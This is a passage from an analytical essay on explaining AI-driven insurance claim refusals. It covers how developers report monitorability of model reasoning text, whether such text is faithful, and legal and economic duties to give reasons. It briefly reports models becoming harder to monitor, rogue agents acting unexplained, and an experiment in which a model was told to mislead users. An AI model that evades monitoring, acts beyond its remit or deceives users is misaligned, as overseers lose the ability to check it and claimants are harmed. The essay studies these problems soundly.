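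The prospectus also covers liability for agents. An agent in the insurer's service might pay or refuse claims without waiting for a handler. Reuters saw a version of the prospectus in September, and its *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) reported that customers and users might sue Anthropic over the acts of rogue agents, and that the law is still uncertain. Anthropic doubted that the liability caps in its contracts would be "enforceable or adequate" against such claims, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. It also said that nobody has settled when an agent's action legally binds the organisation that deployed it. A vendor that, in the third year, gave its triage service the power to pay claims would face the same uncertainty, probably with less money to absorb a loss.

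In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor. The next month, according to ABC News, it said that it had no satisfying explanation for the conduct of one of its own agents, though it suggested that the agent might merely have been too persistent. OpenAI had trained the model, could read its reasoning text and had a strong incentive to find the cause, but it could only report what the agent did and guess at why. A vendor that rents a model has less information than OpenAI had.

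According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging" to monitor than past models, though its reasoning text remained legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models.

Davies and Bearman also checked how much the developers disclose. They started from 21 candidate measures of how well reasoning text supports monitoring, scored each for qualities such as usefulness and feasibility, and chose five. They then compared these five with the latest reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026.

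| Indicator | What it would tell an outsider | Result for all three developers |
|---|---|---|
| Outside access to the reasoning text and details of the model's design | Whether anyone independent can check the developer's other figures | Partial |
| Naturalness | Whether a person can read the reasoning text | Partial |
| Faithfulness | Whether the text reflects the computation | Partial |
| Detection | How much harmful behaviour the monitoring misses | Partial |
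| Uplift | How much the text adds to watching actions alone | Full |

No developer reports all five indicators. Davies and Bearman conclude that full reporting is feasible, emphasising that at least one company has reported each indicator. This is rather generous, because for four of the five they found only partial reports, which may cover a single method or type of task. The companies also define terms such as faithfulness differently, so their figures are hard to compare. The choice of indicators involved judgement too. One author of an earlier version assigned the scores and a second reviewed them, with advice from about ten researchers.

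The five indicators would give the insurer rates for a model. The faithfulness indicator is the most relevant to the insurer's question, but none of the three companies reports a full range of faithfulness tests. Even with perfect disclosure, the vendor could not give a reason for this refusal, but it could say how often the model's reasoning text had passed a named test.

### Whether to call it reasoning

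Some researchers object to calling a model's intermediate output "thoughts" or "reasoning". In the 2025 paper *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University argue that such words suggest a likeness to human problem-solving that nobody has demonstrated, and lead users to trust answers for bad reasons. They prefer the neutral term "intermediate tokens".

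Kambhampati's group trained small models to solve mazes by writing out the steps of a standard search method before giving the route. The models often found a correct route after writing invalid steps. When the group instead trained models on steps taken from unrelated mazes, those models did about as well, and sometimes better on unfamiliar mazes. Text that looks like reasoning can therefore improve a model's answers even if it doesn't show how the model reached them.

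The models in the maze experiments were small and trained from scratch on an artificial task. Commercial models learn from vast amounts of human writing and may make more use of what the words mean. The experiments show that intermediate text can improve a model's answers without describing how the model reached them, but not how often this happens in commercial models. If Kambhampati and colleagues are right, a vendor can't truthfully present displayed thinking as the reason for an answer. The vendor's records, rates and counterfactuals remain as strong as before, because none of them depends on what the intermediate text means.

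Others defend the usual language as useful and roughly accurate. Tomek Korbak and about 40 co-authors, some at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, made the technical case in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). An ordinary model can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence before it writes a token. If it has 60 layers and a problem needs 200 dependent steps, some intermediate results must pass through the text. On problems that hard, the text works as the model's memory, so it is fair to call it reasoning.

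A household claim is probably not that hard. Matching "slow drip" to an exclusion for gradual damage takes few steps, and a large model may do it before writing anything. The argument is therefore weakest for the claim the insurer cares about. It would be stronger for a commercial fire claim that required the model to reconcile dozens of invoices, because the answer would probably depend on the written sums.

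A vendor might also defend "the model thinks the leak was gradual" as useful shorthand, since Mayne and colleagues found that explanations did help predict models' answers. This defence resembles the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the view that it is legitimate to describe a system in terms of beliefs and goals when doing so predicts its behaviour well. But the defence rests on how often explanations help across many cases, so a vendor that uses the shorthand in training sessions should drop it in letters about individual claims.

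### Whether an admission of ignorance is worth anything

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist at Princeton, objects to the emphasis on looking inside models. He calls the assumption that people must understand a system's inner workings before they can use or regulate it well the "fallacy of inscrutability." The phrase is also the title of a 2018 paper by the computer scientist Joshua Kroll, who argued that people can always examine a system through its design, its purpose, and its inputs and outcomes. Kroll also argued that whoever deploys a system has judged it fit for some use and can be asked to show why.

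Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works, relying on what happened to patients who took it. A vendor can likewise offer records, rates and counterfactuals without any theory of the model's computation. Kapoor's objection therefore rules out "nobody can explain these models" as an excuse for refusing an insurer the log, the error rate or a rerun without the postcode.

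The objection has less force when someone needs a reason for a particular decision. A drug trial shows whether a treatment helps patients in general, but the claimant wants to know why the service refused one claim. Rates cannot explain that refusal, and counterfactuals explain it only in part. Kroll's point about fitness for use is also harder to apply when the vendor rents the model. The developer judged the model fit for general use, but the vendor judged it fit for household claims, so the insurer needs the vendor's tests.

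Other critics doubt that admissions of ignorance mean much. The website The State of AI argues that Anthropic could discuss the gravest risks of AI for years without giving up much, because the warnings set it apart as the company that cared about safety. That argument is about threats to humanity, but it applies to unexplained outputs too. A chief executive who says that nobody understands these models reveals nothing a competitor could use, and may even make the product sound more powerful.

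The same critic accepts that a prospectus is different, because a company is legally liable for what it says there. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, reports that Anthropic warned investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". That counts against the view that such admissions carry no risk for the company. Mills calls the filing unusually candid, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds that it plays down the danger "quite a lot".

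Chakravorti's complaint is more relevant to a customer. He argues that the prospectus covers the harm AI could do to Anthropic's shareholders but leaves out the harm the company's products could do to everyone else. He proposes a second document that would have to state who checks the AI's work, and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it. The insurer could use such facts. It cannot tell from a general warning that models are hard to monitor whether anyone looked at the refused claim.

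Some admissions carry more risk for a vendor than others. "We cannot give the model's reason" is true of every vendor of a large language model, so admitting it does little harm, and the insurer learns little about this vendor from it. If the vendor reports that "Handlers disagreed with 12 of 400 refusals", competitors can try to beat that figure and claimants can quote it. Disclosing that "Removing the postcode changes the recommendation" may lead to a discrimination complaint. A customer judging a vendor's honesty will therefore learn more from the rates and counterfactuals the vendor volunteers than from its admission that it cannot give the model's reasons.

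### Two replies to the insurer

An overstated reply might read:

> Our AI carefully reviewed the claim and determined that the leak was gradual. Its reasoning, which we attach, confirms that it applied the policy exclusion and considered no irrelevant factors. The model is 97% accurate, so you can be confident in this decision.

The letter's first sentence gives a reason that the vendor cannot support. The next uses the model's own text as evidence in the model's favor, and claims "no irrelevant factors", which the vendor has not tested. The letter doesn't say that the 97% figure comes from the 400 refusals that handlers checked. It applies the figure to the whole service, although the sample contained no claims that the service recommended paying, and then to a single refusal. A support team could write every sentence in good faith after reading the note and a sales brochure.

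An accurate reply is longer:

> On the date in question, we sent the attached text to the model version named in our log and received the attached recommendation and note. We do not know what reasoning led the model to recommend refusal. The model wrote the note, but we have not established that the note describes how it reached the recommendation. We have since run the same file 100 times on the same version, and it recommended refusal 80 times and referral to a human handler 20 times. It recommended refusal in 30 of 100 runs when we removed every mention of the postcode, and in 20 of 100 when we restored the postcode and removed the plumber's invoice. Both items therefore affected the recommendation, and a postcode is not a ground for refusal under your policy. We ask that a handler decide this claim again without seeing the recommendation. We are testing whether the postcode affects other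 refusals. In the latest check, your senior handlers disagreed with 12 of 400 refusals, but we cannot tell from that figure whether this refusal was right.

This letter contains a record, three sets of reruns and a rate, and it states plainly that the reason is missing. It also shows the insurer that chance played a part. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, 300 runs of a 10,000-token file would cost about $15, plus a little for the answers. Staff time and legal review would cost far more, and the vendor's lawyers may well object to the sentence about the postcode because false or incomplete statements can bring penalties.

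The accurate reply also depends on whether the vendor kept a log at the time and can still run the same model version. Without the log, it cannot show what text it sent. If the developer has withdrawn the version, the vendor can test only a newer one, and must say so, because the newer model may treat the postcode differently. With neither the log nor the version, it could give the insurer only a rate, and a handler would have to decide the claim from the file.

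## Legal duties to give reasons and to make honest claims

In the accurate letter, the vendor admits that it does not know why the model recommended refusal. The claimant is still waiting for an answer, has no contract with the vendor and has probably never heard of it. The law usually requires the organisation that made a decision to explain it. Here that is the insurer, but any knowledge of the model is held by the vendor or the developer.

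### When a supplier's score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. One exception covers decisions necessary to perform a contract, but the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

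The Court of Justice of the European Union's ruling in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) made it harder for an insurer to argue that neither article applies because a handler signs every refusal. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for a loan applicant, and a bank had refused the loan. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, as quoted by the law firm Michalsons. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, a score that was too low led the bank to refuse "in almost all cases".

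The Court was worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not demand the information from SCHUFA, and the bank would have a duty to provide it but generally would not have it.

The ruling sets no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, but an insurer can estimate how heavily its handlers rely on the recommendation. Suppose handlers who see the recommendation overturn 50 of 10,000 refusals a year, while senior handlers who decide a sample without seeing it disagree with 3%, or about 300 in 10,000. The handlers who see the recommendation would then be letting through roughly 250 refusals a year that they might have questioned if they hadn't seen it. An insurer with those figures would struggle to show that people were making the decisions.

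The SCHUFA ruling may not shift the duty to explain a decision to the triage vendor. TLT's *SCHUFA case* explains that the ruling brings credit agencies within Article 22. But a credit agency builds scores from its own data for its own business, which makes it a controller, the party that must honour these rights under the GDPR. A triage vendor that handles the insurer's files on the insurer's instructions is normally only a processor, so the insurer would still owe the explanation. Article 28 requires their contract to oblige the vendor to help the insurer respond to requests for an explanation "insofar as this is possible", but the vendor cannot provide a reason it does not have.

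### What a European explanation must contain

The leading case on what the explanation must contain is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a phone contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked for an explanation, the agency replied that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting" and withheld the rest, citing trade secrecy. The score it sent her even suggested that her credit was very good.

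An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought CK needed her own data, the formula, the value the agency had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

The CJEU held that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. A complete trace of the refused insurance claim would therefore not meet this standard, even if the developer supplied it. CK also had to be able to understand which of her data the agency had used, and the Court ruled that the complexity of the operations did not excuse the agency from explaining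 them.

The Court suggested that, for profiling like CK's, the Austrian court could find it enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. The vendor's reruns with and without the postcode provide this kind of information.

Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU ruled out such a blanket exception. A controller that wants to protect a secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. An insurer in this position could not refuse an explanation merely because the vendor's system prompt was confidential, and it might have to obtain the prompt from the vendor and submit it. The procedure does not help when nobody knows the model's reason, because there is then no information to submit.

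### Information that developers and vendors must pass on

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, is meant to move information down the supply chain before anyone complains, and three of its articles each cover one link in that chain.

| Article | Who informs whom | What they must supply | Date of application |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | The developer of a general-purpose model informs the vendor | The model's capabilities and limitations, its intended tasks, and the type and origin of its training data | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models that were on the market before then |
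| 13 | The vendor of a high-risk system informs the customer | Instructions covering accuracy, known risks and any features that help to explain outputs | 2 December 2027 |
| 86 | The customer informs the person affected by a decision based on a high-risk system | The system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision | Formally 2 August 2026, but probably of no practical use before 2 December 2027 |

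In July 2026, the European Union amended the Act through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Legislators postponed most duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Act will take full effect only in August 2028.

The amendment did not change or postpone Article 86, so that article applies from the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk does not apply to this group until December 2027. A claimant could argue that the right already exists, and a customer could reply that no system in this group yet counts as high-risk. Systems already in service on 2 December 2027 are also exempt until their design changes significantly. Over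 a five-year contract, it may matter a great deal whether moving to a new model counts as such a change.

The insurer's service probably falls outside Articles 13 and 86. The list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) exclude home insurance from that entry, and they exclude claims management even for health insurance. The Commission argues that checking whether a claim is valid under the policy differs from assessing a person's risk. That is a fair reading of the text, but it means that someone refused a health policy will have a right to an explanation, while someone refused payment under the policy will not.

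These guidelines are still a draft, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) says they will not be binding even when final. The classification also depends on what the vendor sells. According to William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services* (2026), a system with a broad purpose is high-risk as a whole if one of its functions is. A vendor that sold one system for both pricing health policies and triaging household claims could therefore make the triage subject to the high-risk rules.

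Article 53 applies whether or not a use is high-risk. It requires the model's developer to give the vendor documentation, which should provide a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do. The developer does not have to explain individual outputs or test the model on household claims, and may protect its trade secrets. The developer of an open model usually need not prepare this documentation, unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. A vendor that chose an open model for transparency could therefore have all the model's parameters but a weaker legal right to documentation.

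For high-risk systems, Article 25(4) also requires the vendor and the supplier of a component to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the vendor needs. The July amendment made breaches of this duty punishable by a fine. This would help a vendor with little bargaining power, though not one whose only product is household triage.

Article 86 requires less than its title, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, may suggest. A person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 covers decisions in which a human plays a real part. A customer could probably comply without describing how the model worked, by explaining that a handler considered the service's recommendation, checked it against the invoice and applied a named exclusion.

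### Specific reasons for refusing credit

For decades, American law has required lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires them to state their specific principal reasons. Telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. Under the official interpretation by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. A lender may use a checklist, but under Appendix C, in the copy published by CustomsMobile, ticking the closest item is not enough if the lender did not actually use that factor.

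A lender still has some freedom in choosing the principal reasons. The official interpretation accepts several methods for scoring systems. The lender may find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below applicants who only just passed, or furthest below all applicants. In a hypothetical case, the two methods give different answers:

| Factor | This applicant's points | Average for those who just passed | Average for all applicants |
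|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 30 | 38 |
| Time in current job | 10 | 15 | 22 |
| Existing debt | 15 | 28 | 30 |

Compared with those who just passed, the applicant is 13 points short on debt and 10 on income, so debt comes first. Income comes first if the comparison is with all applicants, because the applicant is then 18 points short on income and 15 on debt. When a lender uses attribution methods to pick reasons from a more complex model, the result also depends on the comparison group. The regulation allows this as long as the lender uses an accepted method and names real factors.

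The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) applies these rules to complex algorithms. It says lenders may not use an algorithm that leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. It also warns that after-the-fact explanation methods only approximate the model, and that a lender must be able to check the approximation, which may be impossible for a less interpretable model. FedFin's *AI Adverse-Action Requirements* notes that lenders remain responsible even when a third party provides the model.

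The CFPB withdrew that circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. It withdrew a 2023 circular on the use of sample forms at the same time, according to Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025). The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, notes in *Federal Agency Interpretation* that the bureau did not question the content of any of the 67 withdrawn documents. It withdrew them because it had adopted a general policy against issuing guidance.

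Regulation B still requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists three changes that took effect on 21 July 2026, and none of them concerns this duty. One affects the use of proxies such as postcodes, because it removes the "effects test", under which a neutral practice could break the rule if it disproportionately harmed a protected group. Lenders no longer have the bureau's clearest statement on opaque models, but a court could still reach the same result from the regulation's wording.

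None of this applies to the refused insurance claim, because refusing a claim is not refusing credit. Many American states instead follow a model law on claims handling that requires insurers to promptly give a reasonable and accurate explanation of the basis for a denial. A handler who reads the file and finds that the leak was gradual can give such an explanation without knowing anything about the AI model.

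### Secret scores and the vendor's own liability

Public bodies face a further constraint. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), teachers challenged scores that a private company, SAS, had calculated from their pupils' test results. The district used the scores to help decide whose contracts to end. SAS treated its method as a trade secret, so the teachers could not check their scores, and the district did not check them either.

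A federal judge in Texas allowed the teachers' constitutional due process claim to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to verify the scores. He did not order SAS to reveal its method, writing that if a secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the secret intact. The parties settled later that year, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers could not verify.

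The district bore the consequences of its vendor's secrecy. A public office that buys a triage service also risks losing the use of it, even if the vendor has done nothing unlawful. However, constitutional due process does not bind a private insurer, and the 2017 ruling left open what a trial would have decided.

*Mobley v. Workday* concerns the vendor's own liability. Derek Mobley alleged that he had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software, and that the software discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday argued that it was not his prospective employer. In July 2024, a federal judge in California allowed most of the case to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. Mobley alleged that the software took part in hiring decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than only applying criteria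 that employers had set.

In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for the age claims to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could join. That approval did not decide whether the software discriminates, and the case does not create a duty to give reasons. But a vendor that may be liable for discriminatory recommendations has a motive to run the postcode test before a claimant's lawyer asks for it. A claimant in a discrimination case could naturally use the same theory against the triage vendor, whose service also recommends and rejects, although insurance and employment statutes differ.

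### Claims that need evidence

A vendor that owes the claimant no explanation can still face legal action over what it tells its customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising in the United States, requires a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. A company without one breaks this rule even if the claim later turns out to be true. If the company refers to a particular kind of proof, such as laboratory tests, it must have that proof. If it doesn't, the FTC decides how much evidence the company needed by considering, among other things, how much harm a false claim would do, what testing would cost and how much evidence experts would expect.

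In 2025, the FTC settled a case against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing found the tool only 53% accurate on general text, little better than a coin toss, and that its model suited only academic writing. The settlement order forbids Workado from making such claims without competent and reliable evidence.

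The overstated letter to the insurer contains a similar mistake. The vendor has evidence that handlers agreed with 97% of a sample of refusals, but not that the model is 97% accurate.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces separate rules against misleading investors. In January 2025 it settled a case against Presto Automation, which sold an AI system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. The SEC found that Presto had not disclosed that another company owned and operated the technology in the first units Presto deployed. It also found that Presto had claimed to eliminate human order-taking when people were still involved in most orders. Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings.

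Both facts would also matter to a customer, since they show who holds the model and how much of the work it does. But the SEC acts for investors, so a misled customer must rely on its contract or on other law. A customer can still compare a vendor's brochure with what the vendor or the model's developer tells investors, for example in Anthropic's prospectus.

### Misrepresentation, warranty and sales talk

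Between businesses, the remedy for an untrue statement depends on the kind of statement. Sales talk is praise too vague for a reasonable buyer to rely on, and it normally has no legal effect. A misrepresentation is a false statement of fact that leads someone to enter a contract. A warranty is a promise in the contract that something is true, and the party that gave it is liable if that thing is untrue, even if the party was honest and careful.

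| What the triage vendor tells the insurer | Likely classification | What the insurer would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| "The smartest claims service on the market" | Sales talk | Normally no claim |
| Before signing: "In our tests, handlers disagreed with 3% of refusals" | Statement of fact | The figure was false and helped persuade the insurer to sign |
| In the contract: "The service does not use postcodes when recommending refusal" | Warranty | The service did use them |
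| Before signing: "Our AI explains every decision" | Disputed | The statement meant more than that the service attaches a note |

English law on misrepresentation is close to the FTC's approach. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, a customer who shows that a vendor's statement was false and caused a loss is entitled to damages, unless the vendor proves that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement until the contract was made. Adding "we believe" does not always protect the vendor, because courts may treat an opinion as implying reasonable grounds when the speaker is much better placed than the listener to know the facts.

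The postcode promise is the riskiest for the vendor. If a test on 300 refusals found none that depended on postcode, the vendor would probably have reasonable grounds to believe that the service ignored postcodes. Those grounds could defeat a claim for misrepresentation, but they would be no defence to a breach of warranty if postcodes in fact affected 1% of refusals and one of those cases came to light.

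The claim "Our AI explains every decision" is more doubtful. The vendor would argue that the service does attach an explanation to every recommendation, while the insurer would argue that an explanation has to give the real reason. An English court would ask what a reasonable person in the insurer's position would have understood, and the insurer's case would be weaker if it had read about unfaithful explanations in the vendor's technical documents. The overstated letter arrived in the second year, so it cannot have persuaded the insurer to sign the original contract, but it could count if the insurer relied on it when agreeing to an extension.

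### Whether the law asks for a faithful explanation

None of these laws uses the term "faithful explanation", but several use similar language. The CJEU refers to the principles "actually applied", and the CFPB to the factors "actually considered or scored". The official interpretation of Regulation B also forbids lenders from omitting a principal reason, even if the applicant would find it odd. On this reading, an explanation must match what produced the decision, and an organisation that cannot establish the match should not use the model for that decision, which was the CFPB's position in 2022. That position would rule out most direct uses of a language model for lending, but not a system in which the model extracts facts and a written rule decides.

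The other reading is that the law requires an accurate and usable account of the criteria. According to legislative history quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, Congress amended the Act so that applicants would learn, for example, that they had changed jobs too recently. A lender does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against someone, and it can choose between comparison groups that produce different principal reasons. The CJEU accepted that it might be enough to state what would have changed the result, and did not require disclosure of the full algorithm.

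The second reading fits the texts better, because none of them requires an account of the computation. But a plausible note that names the leak and omits a decisive postcode fails under both readings. A vendor therefore can't meet either standard just by passing on the model's own explanation. Rerunning the model on altered files can show which of the tested factors affected the result.

The two readings give different results when the explanation cites an input that did affect the recommendation, but for a different reason. Suppose the model treated the plumber's untidy invoice as a sign of fraud, while the note cites the same invoice as evidence of a gradual leak. Removing the invoice would change the recommendation, so the insurer could truthfully tell the claimant that the invoice made the difference. That might be enough on the second reading, but not on the first, because the principle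 actually applied was suspicion of fraud, and the claimant would spend the appeal arguing about how long the pipe had leaked. Both CJEU cases concerned credit scores, where each factor has a known meaning. A language model has no list of scored factors, and everything in the claim file is in some sense a factor.

The insurer can avoid part of the problem by having a handler decide the claim again from the file. If the handler also refuses it, the insurer can give the claimant the handler's actual reasons. But if the first refusal counted as an automated decision, the claimant's right under Article 15 probably still covers it. The insurer would have to explain that refusal too, using whatever logs and reruns the vendor could supply.

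## How customers come to trust a supplier they cannot check

The insurer must also decide whether to keep the vendor. Suppose the contract lets it leave after three years. By then its managers will have invoices, complaints and some test results, but neither they nor the vendor can inspect the model. If they stay, they will rely on the vendor for what they can check and trust it for the rest.

### What trust in a supplier consists of

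*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party", whether or not one can monitor that party. Much management research uses this definition. Trust rests on beliefs about the other party's ability (having the skills for the task), benevolence (wishing the truster well, apart from any profit motive) and integrity (keeping to principles the truster accepts). The insurer might believe in the vendor's ability but doubt its integrity, for example, if it thinks the engineers are excellent and the sales director is a liar.

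It is less clear what benevolence would mean for a model. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, instead tie trust in an AI system to the belief that it will keep to a stated contract. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) explains this contract as a legal or social agreement on how a machine should behave on a given task, so the term covers more than the signed document. The insurer might trust the service to refuse claims only on policy grounds, but not trust it to estimate repair costs.

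*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) points out that a customer's belief that a system is trustworthy may have no connection with how the system behaves. Trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. An insurer that trusts an AI service because its notes are well written has unwarranted trust, even if the service happens to be accurate.

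The insurer can still assess some of this without seeing inside the model. It can measure ability by having handlers decide a sample of claims again, although it has little reason to assume that good results on ordinary leaks will carry over to an unusual exclusion. It can judge benevolence partly from how the vendor is paid. A vendor that takes a share of the savings on refused claims has an obvious motive to refuse them.

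Integrity is the hardest quality to judge in a vendor that cannot explain its model. People usually judge integrity by comparing what someone said with what turned out to be true. If the vendor said that the service ignores postcodes and a test shows otherwise, the vendor may have lied or may not have known. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that people have trouble telling the two apart. In one experiment, students discussed five questions with a language model and learned the right answer after each conversation. For one group, the researchers had told the model to argue for the wrong answer to the first four questions. Those students noticed that the model was often wrong, but when they rated possible explanations on a seven-point scale, they gave accidental error (5.7) almost the same rating as an instruction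 to mislead (5.9). An honest vendor that does not understand its model can therefore lose its reputation for honesty, and a vendor that lied can claim that it did not know.

### Lemons and credence goods

George Akerlof's 1970 paper *The Market for "Lemons"* shows how hidden quality can destroy a market. Suppose half of all triage services are good and worth €100,000 a year to an insurer, while the other half are poor and worth €20,000. An insurer that cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average, €60,000. If a good service costs €70,000 to run, because its vendor tests it and keeps logs, the good vendors leave. Insurers realise that only poor services remain, and the price falls to €20,000. Insurers can then no longer buy a good service, although they would gladly pay €70,000 for one if they could identify it.

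The buyer of a used car, Akerlof's example, usually finds out within months whether it was a lemon. Michael Darby and Edi Karni (1973) called purchases whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after use credence goods. For example, a driver whose car runs again after a repair still does not know whether it needed the new part. Claims triage is partly a credence good. The insurer can see how fast the service is, but it learns whether a refusal was right only if someone decides the claim again, and it may never learn whether a correct refusal was made for a proper reason.

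*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) studies a standard version of such a market. The buyer's problem is equally likely to be big or small, and only the seller knows which it is. A thorough treatment costs the seller 6 and solves either problem, while a cheap one costs 2 and solves only the small one. The buyer earns 10 if the problem is solved. The seller can cheat by treating too little, by treating too much, or by charging for the thorough treatment and giving the cheap one. A triage vendor could similarly run a difficult claim through a cheap model and bill for a full review.

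In theory, buyers with no protection expect the cheap treatment every time. Competition brings the price to 3, and buyers gain 0.5 × 10 − 3 = 2 on average. If sellers must solve the problem, the price rises to 5 and buyers gain 10 − 5 = 5. In Erlei's experiments with people, liability made the market more efficient, but letting buyers verify which treatment they had received did not. The games were single encounters for small sums, so they leave out reputation, which matters over five years. The results still suggest that an insurer may gain more from holding the vendor liable for wrong refusals than from monitoring how it processes claims.

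Erlei also let sellers hand their decisions to a language model and choose its objective. When buyers could see the objectives, sellers who had told the model to maximise the joint gain won most of the business, and the market outperformed the purely human one. Those gains disappeared when buyers could not see the objectives. In the insurer's case, the nearest equivalent to these objectives is the vendor's system prompt, which the vendor could disclose.

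### When the seller does not know either

Akerlof's sellers know which cars are lemons, and Erlei's sellers receive a perfect diagnosis. The triage vendor knows its costs, instructions and test results, but often doesn't know whether a particular refusal was right. An honest vendor can therefore sell a faulty service without knowing it, so honesty alone is not enough to protect the customer.

A vendor's ignorance of its own product also weakens the usual signals of quality. A generous warranty is normally good evidence, because a seller who knew its product was bad would expect to lose money on claims. But a vendor that has never measured its error rate may gamble on offering the same warranty, while a more careful competitor that has found faults in its own service offers a weaker one. An insurer choosing a vendor by its warranty could therefore end up with the worse service.

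Customers can also infer less from a vendor's silence when they don't know whether the vendor has tested its service. Suppose 100 vendors sell triage services and 25 of the services rely on postcodes. If every vendor has tested for this, 75 publish a clean result and customers can infer that the other 25 services rely on postcodes. But suppose only 40 have tested. Thirty publish clean results, ten withhold bad ones, and the other 60 have nothing to publish. If 15 of those 60 services also rely on postcodes, the silent group has 25 bad services out of 70, or 36%, which is not much worse than the 25% across the whole market. The economist Ronald Dye described this problem in 1985 for company managers, who can withhold bad news when investors are unsure whether the managers have any.

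A vendor that would have to disclose a bad test result may prefer not to run the test. Liability that applies regardless of what the vendor knew removes most of the advantage of not testing, because the vendor would have to pay for losses whether or not it ran the test.

### An experimental market for AI systems

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how buyers behave in such a market. In its experiment, 330 people judged skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews over 30 rounds. In each round, a participant could answer alone or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones, called lemons, 15%. Participants were expected to get about 55% right on their own. Each correct answer earned 30 coins, about ten US cents, and participants learned after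 every round whether the answer was right.

The pool contained three, six or nine lemons, and participants did not know how many. Some saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy label, which was high for every good system but also for a third of the lemons, whose real weakness was poor training data. The design implies the following success rates for someone who always delegates:

| Lemons among the ten systems | Choosing at random | Choosing only high labels | Measured gain from labels, in correct answers per ten |
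|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 0.3 (not significant) |

With six lemons, delegation is worthwhile only with the label. Participants who saw labels earned more in the pools with three and six lemons. They did not delegate more often, but they chose better systems when they did. Participants without labels learned surprisingly little from 30 rounds of feedback. They overestimated the number of lemons when there were three, so they used AI too little, and underestimated it when there were six or nine, so they used AI too much.

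Another 30 participants faced nine lemons and one good system, which they could identify with certainty. They handed over only 58% of decisions, which cost them about a fifth of what they could have earned. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish for control and lingering distrust as possible reasons.

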